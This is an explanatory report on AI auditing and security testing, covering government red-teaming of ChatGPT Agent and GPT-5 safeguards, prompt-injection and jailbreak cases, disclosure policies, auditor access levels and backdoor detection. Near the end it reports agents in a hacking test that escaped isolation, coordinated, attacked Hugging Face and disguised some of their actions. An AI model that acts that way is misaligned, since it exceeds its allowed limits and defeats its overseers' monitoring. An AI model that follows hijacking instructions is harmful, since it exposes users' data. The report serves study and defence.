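Critics worry that companies use weak audits to appear responsible. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. It argues that an inadequate audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harms it was supposed to reduce. In one example, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company in several cases during the same period.

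Even an independent audit that criticizes a company may achieve little. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit that ended in 2020 with a harsh 89-page report. The company promised to adopt more of the recommendations, but not all, and the auditors could not enforce any of them. Similarly, a security audit of the CV-screening service could find the weak password, and the company could leave it unchanged.

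The best defence of narrow audits is that an honest answer to a limited question is useful. A rejected applicant has good reason to care about the impact ratio. The auditor who calculates it may know nothing about computer security, and requiring a penetration test in every bias audit would raise the cost and might produce poor work on both subjects. The German Marshall Fund wants every audit to state who conducted it, what they examined, why, and how, but it doesn't ask for bias audits to include penetration tests.

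Some auditors already do much of this. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144*, on a tool from the hiring software company Eightfold, explains that the auditors observed some of the company's bias-testing procedures, inspected samples of the data and questioned staff. It adds that their decision rests solely on the criteria in the report. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), on the hiring tool pymetrics, defines the selection rate as the share of candidates with a "fit score" of at least 50. Neither report gives reason to think that the auditors tried to break into the tools.

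The defence is weaker when a company advertises its audits in general terms. On the McHire site, Paradox's *Ethical AI* describes "formal, independent audits of our technology" under a heading about Local Law 144. A lawyer would recognise that the heading limits the audits to what that law requires, but a restaurant owner might not. The 2019 announcement made a broader claim about security and did not mention that contractors worked to lower standards. If it had, a customer could have asked which accounts those contractors controlled and who checked their passwords.

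## What security testing by outsiders finds

The researchers who got into McHire in a few hours wanted to know whether a stranger could read other people's job applications, so they tried it instead of working through a list of requirements. Security testers always try to find out what a particular attacker could achieve.

### From threat model to retest

Suppose the company behind the invented CV-screening service hires outside testers. They start with a threat model, which includes an applicant who wants an interview, knows that software ranks the CVs and can submit one file. They agree with the company on what they may attack and what access they will get. Then they follow a CV through the system and look for places where the applicant could interfere with it, such as the file-loading library and the point where the CV's text joins the company's instructions.

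Next the testers submit CVs with hidden text to a copy of the service. If the ranking changes in 30 of 100 trials, they have shown that the attack works. They report it with an estimate of its severity, and the company tries to fix the problem. The testers then retest with the original hidden text and new versions, because otherwise the company wouldn't know whether the fix worked.

A compliance auditor checks whether the service meets each item on a list. The auditor might confirm that staff follow the company's policy on uploaded files, even though text hidden in a file can still be used for an attack. An audit ends when the auditor has checked every item, but a security test could go on indefinitely, so the client usually pays for a fixed number of days. A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that there are none.

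### A code review of YOLOv7

Trail of Bits, a security company in New York, has published a test of this kind on YOLOv7, a popular open-source program that detects objects in images and video. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages, each taking two engineer-weeks. One pair of consultants wrote the threat model, and a different pair then examined the code for ways to carry out the attacks listed in that model.

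The first pair of testers began with the academic papers and user documentation, which they used to identify the system's inputs and their sources, including training images from the internet, configuration files and a model's starting weights. The documentation helped reveal vulnerabilities, but only because experienced testers used it to decide where to look in the code.

The second pair asked, for example, whether an attacker could use a malicious dataset or model file against the system, and whether someone already on the network could take it over. They also asked whether the software libraries were up to date, a question that could have come from a compliance checklist. Many of the simpler checks belong in both kinds of examination.

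Crighton and colleagues reported 12 findings in YOLOv7, five of them high-severity. Seven of the 12 were failures to check incoming data. In the worst cases, an attacker who controlled a configuration file or a ready-made model could run their own code on the user's computer. The researchers concluded that YOLOv7 was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles.

The consultants reviewed the code rather than the trained network's answers, so they would not have learned whether stickers on a road sign could fool the network. They also did not have time to compare every part of the model with its published design. Crighton and colleagues warn readers not to treat the findings as a complete list.

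Other reviewers have found similar problems in machine-learning software. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* counted 15 critical CVEs over two years in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, and two in Jenkins, a long-established tool for building software. JFrog, which sells security products, attributes the difference to the field's immaturity. Researchers may also have looked harder at the newer program. Alpha-Omega, which supports security work on open-source software, commissioned audits of AI projects that covered both traditional vulnerabilities and those specific to language models. The auditors did not arrange their work with the projects beforehand, and they found weaknesses in how the projects were run as well as in their code.

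### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 search for vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST. CAISI had access before the launch, which helped its team understand how the system fitted together, and it later attacked the released version.

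CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, using the agent itself to help find them. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session, and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The team first thought that the product's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which hostile instructions take over the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

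This is OpenAI's account, and there is little to check it against. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the findings. OpenAI does not say how many attempts the 50% figure is based on or whether CAISI tested the fix. Retellings have also introduced errors. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws could not be exploited, but OpenAI attributes that view to CAISI. The difference matters when judging how well OpenAI assesses reports from outsiders.

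The attack succeeded because two ordinary software flaws and a weakness in the model made each other worse. A tester who knew only conventional security might have rated the software flaws as minor, and one who knew only language models might have hijacked the agent without realising how far an intruder could then go. OpenAI credits CAISI's success to a team with both kinds of expertise. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* says that some risks of agents are the same as those of other software, such as flaws in how a system checks who is logging in.

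The combination may also explain the quick repair. An attack that needs several steps fails if the defender blocks any one of them. OpenAI does not say what it changed, but a day is enough time to fix a software flaw and very little time to retrain a model. If OpenAI fixed only the software, the agent may have remained open to hijacking by other means.

### What the UK AI Security Institute was given

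In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The attacker in this threat model is a user who wants dangerous help. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's restrictions on a wide range of forbidden requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

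OpenAI lists the non-public tools and information it provided:

- prototypes of its safeguard systems
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with some guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the models that monitor conversations for safety
- test versions with some safeguards and enforcement switched off, including the system that bans accounts.

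Outside testers find vulnerabilities faster when they have access that ordinary users lack. If they can read the monitor's reasoning, they can see why it flagged an attempt, while an ordinary user sees only a refusal and has to guess the reason. They can switch off one safeguard to check whether the next one works without it. They can also keep trying after an ordinary user would have lost their account.

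UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. Some of the flaws were configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. As with CAISI's findings, some of the problems were in the connections between the model and the software around it. According to VentureBeat, UK AISI's findings included seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent, all of which OpenAI patched before launch.

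OpenAI says that real attackers would not have these resources, so some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find. But once a jailbreak is known, people can often use it without any inside knowledge. Other attacks might work only while a safeguard is switched off, and would not work against the real product. OpenAI does not say how many of the reports were of each kind.

It also reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards improved substantially. After the improvements, anyone developing a universal attack would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished. That protection depends on OpenAI recognising the attacker, who might spread the work over several accounts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its testers received non-public tools and details of the safeguards,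 but it lists no vulnerabilities.

Anthropic had a similar experience when it gave both institutes the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and its classifiers' scores for each attempt. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that this let testers concentrate on promising areas. One universal jailbreak they found led the company to restructure its safeguards, because blocking that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

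Both companies took part voluntarily and chose what to publish. Neither has to repeat the exercise for every model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Flaws found without special access

Independent researchers also find serious flaws in the same products with only a customer's access. In June 2026, the security company Zenity found one in the part of ChatGPT that lets employees build agents for their workplace. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) calls it AgentForger. An attacker could put instructions in a link to ChatGPT, and if an employee clicked the link, the agent builder followed them. The builder could create an agent, connect it to the email and file storage that the employee had already authorised, and turn off requests for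 approval. The agent then kept following the attacker's instructions.

The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* compares this to cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser do something the user never intended. The attack usually triggers a single action, but here that action created an agent that could carry out many more.

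Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and by 8 June OpenAI had fixed it by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. SecurityWeek gives the same dates. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it has a reason to present the flaw as a new class of threat, but the fix shows that the cause was quite ordinary, since OpenAI did not have to retrain a model. Zenity also did not need access to a model's weights to find the flaw.

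Some other flaws took longer to fix. The security firm Radware found that an instruction hidden in an email, for instance in white text on a white background or in tiny letters, could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool leak data from a user's Gmail account. According to The Hacker News (2026), Radware reported this on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI dealt with it in early August, at least six weeks later. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) puts the fix in September. Radware saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

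In November 2025, the security company Tenable published seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques that exposed ChatGPT users' memories and chat histories, and The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had addressed only some of them. Another company, Check Point, found that a single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files. The attack bypassed ChatGPT's guardrails against sending data out by using the Linux system on which ChatGPT ran code. OpenAI fixed that flaw in February 2026.

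The flaw Check Point found and AgentForger both arose where the model connected to other software, so testers can discover this kind of flaw without inside knowledge. Inside knowledge helps more in testing layered safeguards, because outsiders see only the combined result of all the layers. The comparison is rough because security companies publicise their most striking finds, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many flaws its own staff found first.

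### How findings reach developers

Testers under contract know whom to tell about a vulnerability, but other researchers depend on the developer having a channel for reports, such as a bug bounty or a disclosure policy that promises no payment. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 40% ran a bug bounty, while 36% had no public channel. Companies that supply models did best, with 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine-learning platforms.

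Piao and colleagues recorded which kinds of problem the companies' policies accepted. Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

| Kind of problem | How often policies treated it as in scope |
|---|---|
| Breaches of traditional security aims, such as protecting data | 90% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
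| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 17% |

These percentages describe a small group that had already thought about AI, so they probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is. Under most of these policies, a researcher could report the hidden text in the CV-screening service or the detailed scores that let a customer copy its model. Policies that mention AI are also more likely to offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of them, compared with 18% of policies that covered only traditional flaws.

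Jailbreaks remain the hardest flaws to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of frontier models with any concrete process for reporting them. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed. Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks that give help with hacking, requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies.

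Both writers have tried to report jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, including partly redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. He finds that even with his contacts, the companies dispute how serious a flaw is and set their own timetable for fixing it. Both writers have an interest in better treatment for people who report flaws, but their complaint about severity ratings is sound, because a company that privately rates its own flaws has an incentive to rate them low.

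Anthropic says that public bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams can find subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI also think bounties could help against jailbreaks.

A flaw may also affect models from several companies, while the finder reports it to only one. In July 2026, researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. It is meant to send a single report to everyone who needs it (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). At launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

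One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has brokered fixes between researchers and software companies since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that its experts will review each report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies if warranted, and issue CVE numbers. This gives researchers another option when a company doesn't respond, although fixes still require the company's cooperation. Someone also has to sort the reports, and participants at the CVE Program's July 2026 forum stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean greater risk and that staff need to consider whether an attacker could really exploit each one.

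### Why model flaws are hard to patch

A CVE entry works best when a flaw belongs to a particular version of a product and a later version removes it. AgentForger nearly fit this pattern because OpenAI could delete the feature that caused it. A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions fits less well, because it isn't located in any one line of code and many models from different companies share it.

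In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the company's instructions and an applicant's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

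Filters don't solve this, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or mark which part of the text is data. Both make attacks less likely to work, but the flaw remains. Suppose the CV-screening company retrains its model and the success rate of hidden text falls from 30% to 1%. If 20 applicants for a job try it, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 18%. It is unclear at what success rate a CVE entry should describe such a flaw as fixed, or whether a reworded attack that works next month should count as a new one. Retesting also takes more effort, because a tester can often confirm a code fix by repeating the original attack, but has to try many variations on a retrained model, many times each.

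In December 2025, after updating the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI reported that it had trained a language model to attack the agent. The model generates a hidden instruction, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the model uses the agent's reasoning and actions to improve the instruction before trying again. In one example from OpenAI, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. The company then trained the agent against the new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it.

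Even so, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) states that prompt injection "remains an open challenge for agent security" and is unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI expects to work on the problem for years. This is strong evidence, because a company selling a browser agent has an incentive to claim that the problem can be solved. The method has continued to develop, and in July 2026 The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 show that attack success rates have also fallen, though not to zero.

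Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it doesn't consider a disclosure programme the right answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think jailbreaks are easier to fix than developers suggest, because some methods can block a whole class of them from a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may be able to block each known class quickly while attackers keep inventing others. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

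Developers can also limit what a successful attack achieves. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to individual users in June 2026, restricts the tools a hijacked ChatGPT could use to send data out, but users lose some useful features. David C similarly recommends that system designers give a model no more power than the person whose material it is reading.

In the CV-screening service, the rule would prevent a model reading an applicant's CV from opening other people's files or changing the company's instructions. This would protect confidentiality but not the ranking, because the model still has to score the CV, and the applicant wants to change that score. The company could have recruiters check the highest-ranked CVs. If that left too much risk, David C would advise considering whether a language model should do this job.

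## How limits on access shape what auditors can find

OpenAI says the CAISI team that took control of ChatGPT Agent had access to the product before its launch. Most auditors get less access. When they find nothing wrong, the system may be secure, or it may have a flaw in a part the company did not let them examine.

### What an auditor sees with each type of access

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, its gradients and its activations (the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an input), and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as code, training data, documents, internal test results and staff.

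An auditor can have white-box access without outside-the-box access. For example, an auditor with all of the CV-screening model's weights may never have seen the past applications it was trained on or the list of administrators.

| Access | What an auditor could find in the CV-screening service | What the auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Hidden text that changes the ranking, and scores detailed enough to copy the model | The backdoor, and also the flawed library and the weak password unless the auditor may attack the website too |
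| Grey-box | The same, in fewer trials, because the auditor can see hidden text shifting the model's probabilities before it changes a score | The same |
| White-box | The same, with a better chance of finding the backdoor | The flawed library and the weak password |
| Outside-the-box only | The flawed library, doctored training examples, and careless handling of passwords | How often hidden text works, which somebody has to find out by trying it |

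### The case against relying on black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper and colleagues, starts from the fact that AI systems have far too many possible inputs for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction. Suppose the trigger for the backdoor in the CV-screening service is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, and an auditor who tried a thousand every second would need about 32 years to try them all. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and their results depend on those guesses.

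Auditors with black-box access also see only the combined behavior of a model and its safeguards, so they may credit the model with resistance that comes from a filter. A developer who knows the tests in advance can change how the system answers them without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access makes the search for attacks much more efficient. An attacker can also use the gradients that make a model easy to copy, because they indicate which way to adjust each input value. For a small colour image with 3,072 input values, an outsider who estimates the gradient by changing one value at a time needs 3,073 queries for a single step of the search, while someone with white-box access can compute it exactly in one calculation. Better black-box methods need fewer queries, but they still only estimate the gradient.

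Text is harder to attack this way because a word cannot change by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can. Researchers have found ways around this, and some of the resulting attacks look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with more than black-box access can find flaws that attackers could exploit, even though most real attackers have only black-box access. They cite several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which began as white-box attacks on an open model and then also worked on the closed ones. Better access also partly makes up for auditors' shorter time, since an audit may last a week or two while attackers can take months.

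The objection is stronger against attacks on a model's activations, in which the auditor directly alters the numbers inside the model instead of looking for an input that would produce them. These attacks can expose backdoors and other faults that are hard to reach through inputs, and withstanding them is grounds for more confidence in a model. But an applicant can only submit a CV, and there may be no CV that would cause the same failure.

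White-box access is also only as useful as the auditor's tools, which did poorly in the planted-backdoor tests even though the researchers had complete access to the model.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. Internal test results show them what the developer has already tried, so they can try something else. Notes on how the developer built the system can reveal shortcuts, and the training data is the natural place to look for poisoning.

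### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, agree that black-box access is sometimes too little, but argue that every auditor should have at least that, mainly because of the quality of the evidence it provides. If an auditor submits a CV with hidden text and the CV rises to the top of the list, the system has undoubtedly done something wrong. A doctored record in the training data is more ambiguous evidence, since the model may have learned nothing from it.

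They list four further advantages:

- The company does not have to reveal its algorithm or data.
- The same audit works on different kinds of model, and still works after the company retrains one.
- It costs less than the alternatives, so auditors can repeat it often and on many systems.
- Auditors can run it before release and on invented cases, without waiting for harm to occur.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor presumes that the system meets some standard, much as a court presumes innocence, and then calculates how unlikely the results would be if it did. The calculation also shows how much evidence the auditor needs.

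An auditor whose access allows only 100 queries can do everything correctly and still be likely to clear a company that has understated its risk. Suppose the CV-screening company claims that hidden text succeeds at most 1% of the time, and the auditor accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that claim. If the true rate is 1%, 100 trials will produce three or more successes in about 8% of audits and four or more in about 2%, so the auditor should reject the claim only after four. But if the true rate is 3%, this audit will miss the problem about 65% of the time. With 500 trials and a threshold of ten successes, it will miss the problem only about 7% of the time.

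This method suits fairness audits better than security audits. An auditor who measures selection rates wants to know what happens to typical applicants. In the example, the 1% and 3% are success rates for the hidden texts the auditor tried, and an attacker could look for one that works better. Running more trials with the same texts would not show how often other texts would succeed.

Cen and Alur also acknowledge that a black-box audit cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that it may not provide what a court needs. They still consider access to the whole process of building a model unnecessary in many cases, because auditors who must examine large numbers of systems cannot tailor their methods to each one. That is reasonable for a city checking hundreds of hiring tools, but it is a weak reason to restrict the auditors of a single system that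 an attacker would work on for months.

### Audits with too little data

Even simple audits go wrong when auditors get poor data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether people released on parole would reoffend and one predicting who had public health insurance. The auditor only had to measure whether each model treated racial groups differently. The researchers then reduced the quality of the data and counted how often the auditor reached the wrong conclusion.

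In the first scenario, the auditor received only the totals of right and wrong predictions for each group. This was usually enough, even when the company added random noise to protect individuals, unless the sample was very small. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such totals in 2021 when it investigated an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

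In the second scenario, the auditor received individual records with the model's predictions. The parole model slightly disadvantaged Black people, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records, and 25% of samples of 500, wrongly showed a disadvantage for white people. Removing a single important piece of information from the records could also mislead an auditor who then ran them through the model.

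The third auditor had records but no predictions, so had to build an imitation of the model. This worked about as well for a given number of test records. But training the imitation took most of the data, and the auditor would have needed roughly 160% more data to get reliable results for the parole model.

Zaccour and colleagues studied fairness, where the auditor estimates an average. A small sample is much less useful for finding poisoned data, because the auditor is looking for a few odd records. If 1 in 3,000 of the CV-screening company's past applications were doctored, as in the planted-backdoor tests, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 28% chance of including at least one, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble the real records without exposing anyone, could be worse still, because it tends to lose unusual records.

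### Levels of access and assurance

In January 2026, two papers proposed standard levels for how much an outside examination can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades the audit as a whole, using AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that range from a short look at one system to permanent monitoring of a company.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
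|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, incident records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
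| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs that the company has not disclosed | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

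Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026, AAL-3 very difficult, and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought even heavy investment might not produce AAL-3 or AAL-4 before 2027. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

They argue that transparency alone cannot support well-calibrated trust in the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. The argument is convincing for security, since a full public account of a company's defences would help attackers. However, several of the paper's many authors have a stake in the matter because they work for organisations that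 evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Auditing also only moves the problem of trust from the company to the auditor, because the public has to rely on the auditor's summary of evidence it cannot see.

An audit can also describe accurately what it examined but give a misleading picture of the company's overall security. The auditors may have looked at the best-protected product, or settings that the company changed a week later. A company might guard its public service well while leaving the model's weights poorly protected on an internal server. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading developers.

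*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades only the access that evaluators get. AL1 gives them black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2 gives them grey-box access and substantial information, for a model significantly more capable than the last. AL3 gives them white-box access and comprehensive information, for a very large advance or a release that depends on the result. The levels are meant to specify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators but does not define.

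Time also limits what auditors can find. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that fail. Extra information helps little if evaluators have no time to read it. One kind of access often cannot replace another. Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to remain very hard to find with black-box access, even if the evaluator has the full training data.

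Papers define the labels for access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count the ability to train a model further as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or something close to it. Brundage and colleagues describe the access at AAL-1 as black-box even though it includes the model's raw scores for each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues call grey-box. To know what an audit could have found, a reader needs a list of what the auditors could do.

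### METR's review of gpt-oss

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, has published unusually clear accounts of its own access. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could train the model further until it became dangerously good at biology or hacking. OpenAI then asked METR and others to review its methods.

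The reviewers had outside-the-box access. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data used in the attack and transcripts of tests on a different model, o4-mini, and they met its researchers. OpenAI considered a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests and was something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

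METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. One led to a better version of a biology test that had overestimated performance. METR also asked what result would make OpenAI classify a model as highly capable. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but would not disclose them. METR therefore could not check the decision that depended on the measurements it was helping to improve.

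The review took place under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. It made one substantive edit, removing a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Such a comparison could have shown readers what OpenAI changed in response to criticism.

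### An unverified fix for GPT-5.5

A 2026 test of GPT-5.5 ended before anyone outside OpenAI could confirm the company's fix for a jailbreak found during the test. UK AISI's experts had taken six hours to find this universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards against malicious hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps.

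OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration issue prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The Decoder reports that the issue was in the deployed version, while Digital Watch doesn't say where it was. An issue only in the testers' copy would not be evidence about the product, but if the product was affected, customers may have been using safeguards that nobody had tested in that form.

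OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public has only OpenAI's word for this, and that a company with no duty to wait for the institute is judging its own safeguards. Transformer accepts that the new safeguards may be robust, and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans accounts. But the institute had needed only six hours to defeat the earlier version, so a second attempt would have been quick and informative.

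### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, learned at OpenAI's offices.

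They worked there for six days. OpenAI offered two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August to answer questions about the data and supply more complete transcripts. The extra time changed some of their beliefs. For example, they had thought a word that recurred in the agents' messages was the name of a stage in a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work.

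OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. The team could explain how the agents had cooperated but had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses that let them out.

Within those dates, the investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Full access to logs is also less useful when the system under investigation can alter them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had succeeded in disguising some of its actions, though only on a small scale.

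METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than a hundred in the private one. METR states that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions, except those noted in the report. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgements during drafting, although it stands by its findings. Any auditor who depends on invitations must feel this pressure, though few acknowledge it.

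According to The Decoder, METR has since said that, for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, after Anthropic had made the same promise. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access", which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

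| Assessor | What it will examine | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, and chooses which staff the assessors may speak to |
| METR | Models' behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring, with a focus on its largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR itself proposed in October |
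| Transluce | What OpenAI's own tests of models' behaviour leave out | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

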